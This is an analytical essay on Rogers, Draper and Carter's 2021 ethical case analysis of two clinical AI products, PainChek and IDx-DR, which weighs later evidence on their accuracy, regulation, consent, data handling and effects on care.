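# Rogers, Draper and Carter on the ethical evaluation of clinical AI applications

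## The problem the paper addressed and how its method works

Clinical decision support is software that informs a judgement about a patient's diagnosis or treatment, or makes that judgement itself. During the 2010s companies began to sell versions built on machine learning, a form of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program learns from examples, such as labelled photographs, instead of following rules a programmer wrote. By 2018 regulators in the United States, Europe and Australia had cleared some of these products. Engineers and regulators had established ways to check the accuracy of such products, but how to judge them ethically was much less settled.

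In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence clinical applications* (2021), Rogers, Draper and Carter examined two products already in use on patients, from each product's stated aim to its place in care. They call their paper the first detailed analysis of AI systems for clinical decision support. All three are bioethicists, Wendy Rogers at Macquarie University in Sydney, Heather Draper at the University of Warwick in England, and Stacy Carter at the University of Wollongong in Australia. The journal *Bioethics* published the paper online on 28 May 2021 and in its September 2021 issue.

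Rogers, Draper and Carter argue that studying one real product closely, using the concepts of healthcare ethics, reveals problems in patient care that general AI principles leave out or state too vaguely. Healthcare ethics here means judging a tool by carers' duties to patients: to benefit them, avoid harming them, be honest with them, respect their choices and treat them justly. The authors stress three problems: companies made public claims that may mislead, patients and the public had no visible part in developing the tools, and nobody had paid much attention to how the tools affect relationships in care. They conclude that anyone appraising a healthcare AI should explicitly evaluate its ethics against benchmarks, which are stated thresholds that a tool must meet.

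### Many lists of principles, few studies of products

When Rogers, Draper and Carter did their research in 2020, there was already plenty of ethical guidance on AI. Most of it consisted of high-level principles meant for AI in any field. In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) reduced the 47 principles in six prominent documents to five. Four came from bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy (leaving people the power to decide) and justice. The fifth, explicability, was new and combined two questions: how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

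Rogers and colleagues say Floridi and Cowls claimed that these five principles are sufficient for evaluating AI, but Floridi and Cowls made a weaker claim. They left out documents written for a single sector, and wrote that if their framework is comprehensive enough, it can serve as an "architecture" within which others write rules for particular industries. On this reading, Floridi and Cowls invite a separate ethical analysis for medicine. They also conceded that writers use similar terms for different things.

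Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) conducted a much broader review, covering 84 documents. Of these, 88% were released after 2016, and private companies and government agencies issued the most. Eleven principles recurred, but none appeared in every document. Five appeared in more than half: transparency (73), justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). Beneficence appeared in 41, just under half.

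Transparency is the most common of the eleven principles, but the organisations that called for it meant different things by it. Jobin and colleagues filed eight terms under it, including explainability, communication and disclosure. Organisations that asked for disclosure disagreed about what to disclose: source code, the uses of data, the evidence for using AI at all, its limitations, even the money invested in it. They also differed on how to achieve transparency. Audits were proposed mainly by data protection offices and non-profit organisations, and technical solutions mostly by the private sector. If a company publishes the code of a program that reads scans, but no clinic tells its patients about the program, the company can call its product transparent and a patient can reasonably disagree.

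Guidance written for medicine was scarcer. Judging by their titles, only five of the 84 documents concern health care. Rogers and colleagues identified two sets of formal principles, the UK Government's code of conduct for data-driven health technology and the guidance of the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, along with discussion documents from bodies such as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics. They found little ethical work on actual products. Whittlestone and colleagues, in a 2019 research roadmap for the Nuffield Foundation, and Leslie, in a 2020 article on COVID-19, had already urged ethicists to turn from abstract principles to concrete applications, and the paper is a response to them.

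### From a search to a list of twelve issues

No established method existed for an ethical case analysis of an AI product, so Rogers, Draper and Carter developed one. They chose two products with regulatory approval to capture some of the variety in healthcare AI. PainChek, an app that scores pain in people who cannot report it, is assistive because the AI automates part of a judgement and a carer completes it. IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic eye disease, is autonomous because it reaches a diagnosis and a recommendation without a clinician.

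An expert librarian designed the search. It covered five databases of academic literature (Medline, Embase, PsycINFO, Scopus and Web of Science), the sites of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration, and the products' own websites. Rogers, Draper and Carter also followed links from the product sites and searched Google for the product names. The search ended on 30 March 2020. The analysis used 15 items, counting each website as one. For PainChek, these were five academic papers, one regulatory document, the product website and one media report. For IDx-DR, they were three academic papers, one regulatory document, the product webpage, a YouTube video and an FDA press release.

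Rogers then wrote a description of each product, using a fixed template that covered its aims, how it works, the evidence for it, its regulation and data handling, and its funding and other matters. Draper, Carter and a research assistant reviewed the descriptions, which were detailed enough for readers to see the basis for each later claim.

Two authors independently analysed each of the two cases. Rogers analysed both, and Draper and Carter took one each. Each wrote a memo that set out the ethical issues she thought important, with evidence and argument for each issue. They compared the memos, noted where they agreed, and discussed their differences until they resolved them. They then arranged the remaining issues along the AI life cycle, the stages that run from a tool's stated aim through design, testing and approval to its use in care.

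Rogers and colleagues analysed the material inductively, reading it first and naming the issues as they found them, because they wanted to identify the particular issues that these two products raised. A deductive analysis would have started with a fixed list of codes, such as the five principles of Floridi and Cowls, and looked for passages that fit. Another reason, which they leave unstated, is that they wanted to know how well the existing principles capture what matters to patients, and coding the material by those principles would hardly have shown what the principles leave out. They acknowledge, though, that their existing expertise informed the work.

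The paper identifies twelve issues. The table lists them in their original order, with the ethical concepts behind each. It uses "honesty" for the paper's term "veracity", which means avoiding deception.

| Issue | What the analysts looked at | Ethical concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hype | Whether public claims about the tool outrun the evidence | Honesty, beneficence, non-maleficence, trust |
| Goal | What good the developers hope to do for patients | Beneficence, non-maleficence, equity, social justice |
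| Algorithm | How the program reaches its output, and which data trained it | Honesty, justice, trust |
| Evidence | How good the research is behind claims that the tool works | Beneficence, honesty, patient and public involvement |
| Harm | How the tool could leave patients worse off | Non-maleficence, trust |
| Regulation | Which approval the tool holds, and how much proof that approval requires | Beneficence, non-maleficence, trust |
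| Liability | Who answers in law for harm | Responsibility, justice |
| Conflicts of interest | Who paid for the research, and what guarded against bias | Beneficence, non-maleficence, honesty, trust, relationships of care |
| Data | Consent, storage and later uses of patients' data | Autonomy, privacy, honesty, trust |
| Delivery of care | Effects on the work of care and on relations between carer and patient | Relationships of care, equity, social justice |
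| Social justice | Effects on access and on health inequalities | Equity, social justice |
| Cost | Expense compared with usual care, and what else the money could buy | Beneficence, resource allocation |

The order is only loosely chronological, since hype comes first even though a company promotes a product hardest once it is on sale. Arranging the issues by stage is useful because different people can act at each one. Honesty, for instance, bears on five of the twelve issues, from advertising to data handling. Rogers, Draper and Carter argue that tying an issue to the stage where it arises helps to settle who should deal with it.

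### Where the method is weak

Two products are too few to show how common any of these problems is. Rogers and colleagues describe no procedure for picking these two from the other approved tools, and both analyse images of a patient to detect a condition. A program that drafts clinical notes or predicts which patients will deteriorate might raise other issues. But the thesis does not need a survey, because one good example is enough to show that a close study can expose a problem that a list of principles states too loosely. Rogers and colleagues offer the paper as a potential blueprint and ask for more cases from which to build an inventory.

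A more serious worry is that the analysts had so much in common. All three gave invited talks at a workshop on AI and medicine at Warwick in September 2019. CIFAR (2021), the Canadian research institute that funded the workshop, lists Draper and Rogers among the workshop's four leaders. According to Macquarie University's *Ethical futures*, the organisers wanted to know how AI might affect the professional values that protect patients. CIFAR also sponsored *Evaluation of artificial intelligence clinical applications*.

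Rogers trained as a doctor and worked in general practice before moving into medical ethics, as she recounts in Macquarie University's *Five minutes with... Wendy Rogers*. Draper took a doctorate in philosophy but built her career in medical schools, according to Live Forever Club's *Heather Draper*. Carter's background is in public health and in deliberative democracy, the practice of having ordinary citizens weigh a policy question together, according to University of Wollongong's *Stacy Carter*. Given these backgrounds, it is not surprising that they noticed the absence of patients and the public. Nor is it surprising that they listed conflicts of interest, since Rogers's research interests include conflicts between surgeons and device developers, according to IDEAL Collaboration's *Wendy Rogers*.

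The procedure did little to offset this. Rogers wrote both descriptions and analysed both cases, so each pair of memos had one author in common. The paper does not report how often two memos disagreed or about what, and it has no limitations section. By comparison, Jobin and colleagues report assigning 3,457 codes, 1,180 of them on ethical principles, and include a section on the weaknesses of their review.

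The best defence is that readers can inspect the reasoning. Each memo had to include evidence and argument for every issue, and a sceptical reader can check the published claims against the descriptions. A shared outlook also seems more likely to have left issues off the list than to have added spurious ones. A nurse, a health economist or a software engineer would probably have added items or weighed them differently, but it is hard to see which of the twelve they would have removed.

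Rogers, Draper and Carter interviewed no patients, care staff or developers. This is awkward because their paper criticises developers for leaving patients out, and it limits what they can say about relationships in care, which documents hardly record. To learn whether a carer pays more or less attention to a resident when using an app, researchers need to watch and ask. Rogers and colleagues accept this when they call for empirical research on how particular tools affect patients, the public and healthcare providers. Studying documents is still a sensible first step, and another team can repeat the study without anyone's permission. Carter has since moved towards consulting people directly. A conference listing, *Dr Stacy Carter*, has her presenting a session in December 2024 on a national citizens' jury about AI in Australian healthcare.

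The reliance on public documents matters most, because the authors count missing information as a finding. Their summary of the twelve issues reports missing or scant information on ten issues for PainChek and five for IDx-DR. A company may well hold consent forms, cost studies or descriptions of its training data that it has never published. Information can also appear soon after a search closes. On 30 March 2020 the authors could find nothing on legal liability for either product. Later that year the company behind IDx-DR indicated that it was liable for the accuracy of the diagnosis, and the authors included this in their summary even though it came after their cut-off date. They do not say whether they looked again for PainChek.

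Rogers and colleagues' strongest answer is that missing public information is itself a failure of openness. A care home manager deciding whether to adopt an app, or a daughter wondering whether to trust its score, has little information beyond the public record, so a document in a company's files doesn't help them. They hold that carers and companies have an ethical duty to provide some of this information, because avoiding harm requires telling people about possible harms and justice requires saying who is liable.

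This answer works for openness but less well for the other concepts in the table. If the published trials of a tool do not explain how people with dementia came to take part, their families can fairly complain about disclosure. But the researchers may still have obtained proper consent, and only their own records could show whether they did.

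## PainChek, an app that scores pain in people who cannot report it

A person with severe dementia may be unable to say whether they are in pain. Carers then have to judge from signs such as groaning, grimacing or pushing help away, and they can easily miss pain that needs treatment. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* (Félix, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) cites a systematic review of long-term care that found dementia was the diagnosis most often linked to lower prescribing of painkillers.

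Paper checklists of pain signs exist, but carers do not always use them, and two carers may score the same resident differently. Researchers at Curtin University in Perth developed PainChek, hoping that automating part of the assessment would make it more objective and less prone to error. PainChek Ltd now sells the app, which has so far been used mostly in Australian care homes.

### From a face scan to a score

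The carer points a phone or tablet at the resident's face for about three seconds. The AI checks for nine small movements, such as a lowered brow, tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. All nine come from the Facial Action Coding System, a catalogue of facial muscle movements. The carer then answers 33 yes/no questions in five more domains: voice (9 items), movement (7), behaviour (7), activity (4) and body (6). The questions cover signs such as moaning, guarding part of the body, resisting care and fever.

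The app turns the 42 answers into a score and places it in a band: no pain (0–6), mild (7–11), moderate (12–15) or severe (16–42). The carer decides how to respond and can repeat the assessment later to see whether treatment helped.

Rogers and colleagues found no information on how the app weights the items. Atee, Hoti and colleagues (2022) explain the rule in *Faces of Pain in Dementia*, their study of the app in everyday use: each item counts 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the app adds them up. This is consistent with PainChek's support page, where the company tells users that a total of up to six indicators counts as no pain. The rule may already have been in print when Rogers and colleagues did their search, because Atee and colleagues credit it to Atee, Hoti and Hughes (2018), *A Technical Note on the PainChek™ System*, one of the five papers they reviewed.

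Each item is worth one point, so it is easy to work out how much the AI can change a result. The four residents below are invented.

| Resident | Facial items found by the AI | Items entered by the carer | Total | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0 | 9 | Mild |
| B | 0 | 8 | 8 | Mild |
| C | 4 | 8 | 12 | Moderate |
| D | 0 | 16 | 16 | Severe |

Resident A shows every facial sign the AI can detect and still scores only "mild". This would hardly ever happen, as PainChek says the app will rarely record even five to seven facial features. The company also says facial changes alone may not mean pain. B and C look the same to the carer, but the four facial items raise C's score from "mild" to "moderate". D scores "severe" without any contribution from the AI.

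### How much of the assessment is automatic

PainChek's website said that the app used AI, facial recognition and smartphone technology to "intelligently automate the pain assessment process". Rogers and colleagues thought this oversold a product in which AI supplies nine of the 42 items. They also worried that such claims encourage the belief that newer technology means better care, which makes a care home without the app look outdated.

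Later evidence supports Rogers, Draper and Carter on the size of the AI's role. Across the 22,194 assessments that Atee and colleagues analysed, the facial items contributed an average of 1.16 points to an average total of 5.0, just under a quarter. The version that Félix and colleagues tested also has a manual mode, which lets carers do without the AI by marking the facial signs by hand.

Counting points understates the AI's value in one way, because the AI takes over a part of the job that people do badly. Atee and colleagues cite research in which professional carers were no better than other people at reading pain in the faces of people with dementia. The automated part may also be fairer than the rest. Brett and Severn, who reviewed the app for Canadian health services in about mid-2023, describe a study in which Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander residents had lower total scores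 than other residents. The difference disappeared when the researchers used only the facial items. Carers may have under-recorded signs of pain in Indigenous residents, but nobody can be sure without a separate measure of pain.

However, the AI's nine items are not equally informative. Cheek raising was the most common in the 2022 data, appearing in about a quarter of assessments, but it is also part of an ordinary smile. PainChek defends including it because people sometimes smile through pain. Cheek raising and a horizontal stretch of the mouth each add one point to the score. But when Atee and colleagues took the other facial movements into account, the mouth stretch raised the odds of a moderate or severe score more than fourfold, while cheek raising did not raise them significantly.

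The criticism of the wording is still valid. "Partly automates" would have been accurate and still described a useful product. The complaint that outsiders could not see how the score was produced no longer holds.

### The evidence that it works

The research available to Rogers and colleagues came from the team that developed the app. It compared PainChek, and an earlier version called ePAT, with the Abbey Pain Scale, a paper checklist. The app's scores correlated with the checklist's, and different raters using the app gave similar scores. Rogers and colleagues judged the studies to be at high risk of bias. No study had more than 40 participants. Most raters already knew the app and the residents, and they were not blind to residents' diagnoses or treatment. Companies set up to sell the product funded every paper but the first.

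The choice of comparison was also odd, because the developers had built the app partly to overcome the weaknesses of the Abbey scale and then used that scale as the standard. A close match can show that the app is about as good as the Abbey scale, but not that it is better. Atee and colleagues explain that the developers chose the cut-offs between bands to agree with the Abbey categories, so some of the match was built in.

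In 2021 there was no independent evaluation of PainChek. Brett and Severn found none two years later, and noted that 90% to 100% of the participants in the studies were white. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025) came close to providing one in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*. All three work in London for a university or the National Health Service. They tested the app on 63 people with dementia in two general hospitals, 64% of them white British and 23% Black. The raters did not know the patients' medical history, pain history or painkillers, but they asked a ward nurse about recent behaviour.

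The correlation between PainChek scores and scores on PAINAD, another observational pain scale, was 0.53 when patients were at rest and 0.79 after they had moved. A perfect correlation would be 1. The correlation with the Abbey scale at rest was 0.76. Sampson and colleagues concluded that the app is valid and reliable for these patients.

PainChek's bands look less reassuring than its raw scores. At rest, 85.8% of PainChek ratings were "no pain", whereas PAINAD indicated pain in 39.7% of patients and the Abbey scale put 42.9% in at least its "mild" category. These patients could not reliably report their own pain, so we cannot tell which scale was right. But if the two older scales were roughly correct, a nurse who relied on PainChek's bands would have missed well over half of the patients in pain. Hospital patients differ from the care-home residents for whom the developers set the cut-offs,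 and staff may know too little about a new patient to answer questions about the past week. Even so, the result is a good reason to recheck the cut-offs.

Agreement between raters is also hard to interpret. Two people using the app on the same resting patient chose the same band 78% of the time, but raters will often agree by chance when nearly every patient is in the "no pain" band. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was only 0.15 at rest (0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Sampson and colleagues also calculated a statistic designed for such lopsided data, which was 0.76. I would not rely heavily on either statistic because so few patients were outside the "no pain" band.

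The app now has many users. Atee and colleagues studied 3,144 people whom care staff assessed between September 2017 and March 2019. In *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*, Hoti, Vahia and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,125,022 assessments of 89,230 residents in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Both teams used the company's database and included inventors of the app.

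These large numbers are weak evidence of accuracy, because both studies mainly compare parts of the PainChek score with other parts. Hoti and colleagues built their measure of carer burden from 11 of the app's own items, and acknowledge that this overlap may inflate the link they found between burden and pain. Atee and colleagues had no data on residents' ethnicity, medication, other illnesses or type of dementia. At least half of their participants had only one assessment, so they had no second score to show whether treatment had worked.

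None of these studies measured whether residents got better pain relief. This was the most important gap in 2021, because a pain score benefits a resident only if somebody acts on it and the treatment helps. Brett and Severn found no study of the app's effect on pain management, but they did find an economic case study by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, which valued the health benefits at A$1.4 billion over ten years. CSIRO assumed that PainChek would cut the years lost to disability by 5%, which is the effect that needs testing.

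Better evidence may come from an Australian hospital trial listed by Brett and Severn, which is planned for 200 patients and has outcomes that include painkiller use, falls and length of stay. Hoti and colleagues cite a 2023 evaluation, which two of them co-wrote, of a programme to reduce distress in people with dementia. That programme had several components, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one of them.

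### Approval and public money

Australia's regulator cleared PainChek in 2017 as a Class 1 device, the lowest risk category, which also includes tongue depressors. Class 1 devices are checked very little for safety or efficacy. Rogers and colleagues point out that patients may not know this and may take any approval as a guarantee. Europe, Canada and Singapore also cleared the app, according to *Evaluation of the Psychometric Properties of PainChek® in UK Aged Care Residents* (2021), a later care-home study.

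The United States has since applied a stricter standard. In October 2025 the FDA (2025) granted PainChek a De Novo classification, its route for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on the market. It placed the app in Class II, for use by trained staff to assess pain in non-verbal nursing-home patients with moderate to severe dementia. The main risks the agency identifies are inappropriate treatment after a falsely high score and untreated pain after a falsely low one.

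To limit these dangers, the FDA attached special controls, which are conditions specific to this type of software. The company must test the app on the intended patients against a relevant clinical standard and show that users can operate it correctly from the instructions alone. The label must summarise the test results, describe the patients whose data the developers used to build the algorithm, and name any groups for whom the app may not work well.

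This partly answers the 2021 criticisms that nobody outside the company knew what data had trained the algorithm and that there was no evidence the app worked across ethnic groups. American buyers should now get a description of the training population and the demographics of the test patients. The classification order itself contains no test results.

In 2019, well before this level of scrutiny, the Australian government awarded the company A$5 million. Of this, A$4.4 million paid for 100,000 licences for people with dementia in residential care, A$500,000 for training materials and an evaluation report, and A$100,000 for a final report. The government was funding use across the country when the largest published study had 40 participants. That is defensible if the programme was meant to produce better evidence, in which case the evaluation matters more than the licences.

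Rogers and colleagues noted that the website did not give the price of a licence, but their figures for the grant imply about A$44. Brett and Severn later reported a Canadian price of $50 per bed per year, including training and support. Care homes also have to pay for phones or tablets, Wi-Fi and the time staff spend on the training. Whether the app is worth this depends partly on how much of carers' time it takes, and estimates vary. Sampson and colleagues estimated that an assessment takes one minute, compared with two for PAINAD. When Félix and colleagues asked 19 newly trained Portuguese carers to assess a fictional resident while thinking aloud, it typically took over five minutes, though thinking aloud slows people down and practice would speed them up. This research does not yet include a proper comparison of costs with usual care.

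### Consent and stored data

Most of the people the app is meant for cannot consent to its use. Rogers and colleagues could not tell how the developers had obtained consent from people with dementia in their trials. Researchers can be open about this, as Sampson and colleagues were in the London hospital study. They report that trained staff assessed each patient's capacity to decide. Of the 63 patients, one consented personally, family members agreed on behalf of 56, and a senior clinician not directly involved in their care agreed for the other six.

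Consent is less clear in everyday use. The company's policy required carers to have the consent of the person they were assessing, which is a strange condition for an app aimed at people with advanced dementia. According to Atee and colleagues, the company's contract with care homes lets it use aggregated data for any purpose, provided the home has obtained all the necessary consents. This makes the home responsible for consent, and a relative who agreed to a pain check may not realise that the results can also be used in research.

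It is also unclear whether the company keeps pictures of residents. Rogers and colleagues write that the app collects and stores facial images, and that there is a risk of a breach because the company uses Amazon's cloud. But PainChek tells carers that the app scans the face and "does not actually take a photo", and advises them not to tell residents that they are taking one. Atee and colleagues do not include images in their list of the data recorded at each assessment. Brett and Severn say that the system does store facial images, but they cite Rogers and her co-authors for this, so they do not confirm it independently. The choice of Amazon seems a minor matter, since a great deal of health data sits on commercial clouds, and it matters far less to a family than what the company keeps and for how long.

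### What the score does to the carer's judgement

Rogers and colleagues suggest that the app could change care in two opposite ways. Filming a resident's face might make the carer more attentive to the resident. Or the carer might give pain relief according to the app's score, whatever the resident says or does. The second would be automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own observations.

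Automation bias takes an unusual form here, because most of the score consists of the carer's own observations, and the danger is that the carer will defer to the label the app puts on them. A resident with a painful injury might groan, guard one hip, resist care, lower her brow and close her eyes. Counting the injury, that makes six items, and the app reports "no pain". A carer looking at her would conclude otherwise, and ought to act on that. The FDA allows the app only as an aid alongside other clinical information, and requires the product's labelling to say so. This is the right rule, but a written warning may not do much for a tired care assistant on a night shift.

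PainChek could also affect whose account of pain people believe. Doctors and nurses have often doubted patients who say they are in pain. Philosophers call it testimonial injustice when prejudice leads a listener to give someone's word less credit than it deserves. A score from an app can make this worse, because it looks objective and a confused resident's complaint does not. But it can also help a care assistant who has been saying for days that a resident is in pain, because a doctor may take a score of 14 more seriously than the assistant's word.

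The company answers that carers should not use this scale on anyone who can report pain reliably. Atee and colleagues say that trainers told staff to check by asking simple questions, such as whether the resident had any pain, aching or soreness. They also accept that some people with moderate to severe dementia can still describe their pain. The carer has to decide whose reports are reliable, and may disregard a resident who is describing real pain. If a resident says her leg hurts, the carer should believe her even if the app gives her a score of only 4.

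There is little evidence on how carers use the app in practice. Brett and Severn describe an interview study in one care home, where residents, relatives and carers found the app helpful. Some relatives and carers worried about privacy and wanted experienced staff to do the assessments. Interviews can record opinions, but to detect automation bias researchers would need to examine cases where the score and the carer's own impression disagree, and see which one determines whether the resident gets pain relief.

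## IDx-DR, a system that screens for diabetic eye disease without a clinician

IDx-DR is a harder test of the case-analysis method than PainChek because Rogers and colleagues judged the research on IDx-DR rigorous. They also accepted its main advertising claim, that it was the first autonomous AI the FDA had approved. Any ethical problems they found would therefore be ones that good technical evidence does not resolve.

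Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, is a leading cause of blindness in working-age adults. Fluid can also collect at the centre of the retina, a condition called macular oedema. People often notice no symptoms in the early stages, when treatment works best, so American guidelines recommend a yearly eye examination.

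Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes keep to that schedule. The examination usually requires a separate appointment, which may be far from home, and may involve eye drops that widen the pupils and blur vision for an hour or more. In *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024) also list anxiety and misinformation about why the test matters as barriers. The company IDx designed its system to do the test in the primary care clinic, which these patients already visit.

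### From photograph to referral

Clinic staff with no experience of eye photography can learn to run the system in one four-hour session. The operator takes two photographs of each eye, and an image-quality algorithm checks them within seconds. In the testing protocol, if the images failed three times, the operator would widen the patient's pupils with drops and try up to three more times.

A second algorithm makes the diagnosis. It contains separate detectors for signs of retinopathy, such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels), bleeding and fatty deposits. Most are neural networks, which the developers trained on more than a million small patches of retinal images. Another program combines the detectors' outputs into a single result. If the system finds macular oedema, or retinopathy that is more than mild, it recommends seeing an eye specialist. Otherwise it recommends another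 test in 12 months.

The developers call this design "clinically inspired" because the detectors pick out the same marks that an eye doctor looks for. The alternative is to train a program on whole photographs labelled "diseased" or "healthy", in which case it may rely on patterns that have nothing to do with the disease. The algorithm is also "locked", so it does not change as it processes new patients. A clinic therefore keeps using the program that researchers tested, with any faults it has, until the company issues a new version.

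### The 2018 trial, worked through for 1,000 patients

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care practices (*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, 2018). Clinic staff examined each person with IDx-DR. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a cross-sectional scan of the retina. Expert readers at a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded these images without seeing the AI's results.

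Among the 819 people with complete results, the system flagged 87.2% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) and cleared 90.7% of those without it (its specificity). The targets, which the researchers had discussed with the FDA, were 85% and 82.5%. The formal statistical test was less demanding, and for sensitivity it was designed to rule out a true figure below 75%. The system could produce a result for 96.1% of patients, though nearly a quarter needed the drops first.

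In the trial 23.8% of participants had more than mild disease. The table applies the trial's figures to 1,000 patients with usable images.

| | Referred to a specialist | Told to return in a year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild disease | 208 | 30 | 238 |
| Mild or no disease | 71 | 691 | 762 |
| Total | 279 | 721 | 1,000 |

The system misses 30 people who need a referral and refers 71 who do not. About one in four referrals is unnecessary, and one in 24 people told to come back in a year already has disease that a specialist should see. Most of the missed cases would be moderate. In the trial, the system caught 37 of the 38 people whose photographs showed sight-threatening disease, and 47 of 51 when the readers also used the scans. An unnecessary referral takes time and causes worry, but the specialist will normally notice the error before any treatment.

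An ordinary clinic would probably see less disease than the trial did, because midway through the trial the researchers began recruiting people with high blood sugar to ensure enough cases. Among the 500 participants who joined without that selection, 19.4% had more than mild disease. At that rate, for every 1,000 people screened, the system would miss 25 who had it and refer 75 unnecessarily.

Rogers and colleagues record the algorithm as effective in all racial groups. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant effect of race on accuracy among the 819 participants they could fully analyse. Black participants made up 28% of that group, but 47% of the 73 people who completed the procedures and could not be fully analysed. Abràmoff and colleagues report no significant racial difference between the two groups, but a difference this large between Black participants and everyone else is unlikely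 to be due to chance. Of the 73, 40 lacked a complete grading from the expert readers, and the other 33 had images the system could not use. A clinic should check whether unusable images are more common in some racial groups than others.

### How far outsiders limited the company's influence

IDx paid for the trial, and some of its authors had shares, patents or jobs connected with the company. To limit the effect of these interests, the company hired a contract research organisation, Emmes, to manage and audit the data. A second firm locked the algorithm, held the results and denied IDx access to both until the trial ended. Rogers and colleagues contrast this with the PainChek studies, which reported no such safeguards.

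These arrangements made it hard for anyone at the company to alter the results, but they did not affect the choice of what to measure. With advice from the FDA, the researchers designed the trial to measure diagnostic accuracy, which the agency needed to know when it authorised the device in April 2018 through its De Novo route. Europe had allowed IDx-DR onto the market in 2013, four years before the trial began, as a Class IIa device, a category that also includes dental drills.

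Rogers and colleagues write that two Dutch studies, with over 3,000 patients in total, "validated and replicated" the trial's results, but "replicated" is too strong. The first study, of 1,415 people, found a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 84% under one European grading scheme. But its sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was only 62% to 64%, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a 2025 review of AI for diabetic retinopathy.

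Verbraak, Abramoff and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of a Device for the Automated Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, tested a European version on 1,616 people. It caught every sight-threatening case, though there were few. For more than mild disease, sensitivity was 79.4% and specificity 93.8%. In the 1,000-patient example, that sensitivity would mean 49 missed cases instead of 30. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from 66.5% to 87.9%, so the true figure could be as good as the American one or well below the 75% that the American trial aimed to rule out. The study was not independent, since IDx funded it and all but one of its authors disclosed financial ties to the company, as Physician's Weekly reported.

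Together, the Dutch studies support the view that the system is useful for screening, but they leave more doubt about how many cases it misses than a reader of the ethical analysis would expect.

### When the test harms and when it helps

An ophthalmologist who examines someone for retinopathy may also notice glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, or macular degeneration, which impairs central vision. IDx-DR is not designed to detect either. If its result is negative, no specialist examines the patient's eyes, and the patient may take "no diabetic eye disease" to mean "healthy eyes".

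Abràmoff and colleagues had raised this themselves, reporting that the system did not flag 6 of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, or 13 of the 26 with possible signs of macular degeneration. They estimated that about two of the six had some form of glaucoma. In their defence, they point out that good evidence supports screening for retinopathy but not for these other diseases. That is a fair reason to build a tool that looks for one disease, but it doesn't justify letting patients misunderstand the result, which a clinic can mostly prevent with one sentence about what the test leaves out.

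Rogers and colleagues add that the harm depends on the care a patient would otherwise have received, even when the device's accuracy is the same. A patient who would have seen an ophthalmologist loses the chance of an incidental finding, while one who would have had no examination loses nothing and may be better off overall.

Suppose only half of the 1,000 patients would otherwise have seen a specialist, and that specialist never misses retinopathy. The specialist would find 119 of the 238 cases, while IDx-DR would find 208 by screening all 1,000 patients. But real specialists do miss cases. Abràmoff and colleagues cite studies in which ophthalmologists looking into the eye detected between 33% and 73% of cases, judged by the same kind of standard. The AI may therefore be better than a specialist at detecting retinopathy, but it is a poor substitute for a specialist's examination of the rest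 of the eye. A clinic that offers it first to people who have missed their examinations gets most of the benefit with the least harm to those already in specialist care.

### What the company is liable for

In 2020, after the paper's search had closed, the company accepted liability for the accuracy of the diagnosis, with what Rogers and colleagues call "some caveats". *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review published in March 2026, confirms that the manufacturer takes on this liability by contract and describes the arrangement as exceptional.

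The company's promise about accuracy is sensible, since a family doctor cannot check a diagnosis that the system makes alone. But it covers only part of what can go wrong. On its face, it does not help a patient who receives an accurate result about retinopathy but whose glaucoma goes unnoticed, or a patient whom the system correctly refers but nobody helps to book an appointment.

Trial participants gave written consent, but Rogers and colleagues found nothing on the product's website about where patients' images go after screening or who may reuse them. A retinal photograph is harder to recognise than a face, but it too can identify a person and reveal facts about their health.

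### Whether more people get examined

IDx, now called Digital Diagnostics, promised better access to eye care, lower costs and eventually less blindness. In 2021, Rogers, Draper and Carter found no evidence of any of these benefits in practice. Researchers have since produced more evidence on access than on costs or blindness, some of it published under the product's later name, LumineticsCore.

The best evidence comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial of 164 patients aged 8 to 21 at a diabetes centre in Baltimore, which Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) reported in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*. Half were offered the AI examination on the spot. The others got a referral to an eye care provider and an explanation of why it mattered. All 81 patients in the AI group completed an examination, compared with 22% of the control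 group within six months. The AI group's completion rate is unsurprising because the test took place during the study visit, but that convenience is what the product offers.

In the trial's second result, 64% of the 25 patients whom the AI flagged went on to see an eye care provider, compared with 22% of the control group. This comparison needs care because the 25 had just heard that they had eye disease, while the control patients had only heard that they should be checked. A specialist's review of the images put specificity at 78.9% and sensitivity at 100%, which implies that about 15 of the 25 did not have the disease. The device's label excludes people under 22, so this use was outside its authorisation. False alarms matter more in young people because few of them have retinopathy.

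A trial of a different AI system in Rwanda isolates the effect of immediate results more cleanly. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* reports that the researchers randomised only patients whom the AI had already flagged. Of those told immediately, 51.5% went for specialist care, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. Immediate results seem to help, but by less than ACCESS suggests.

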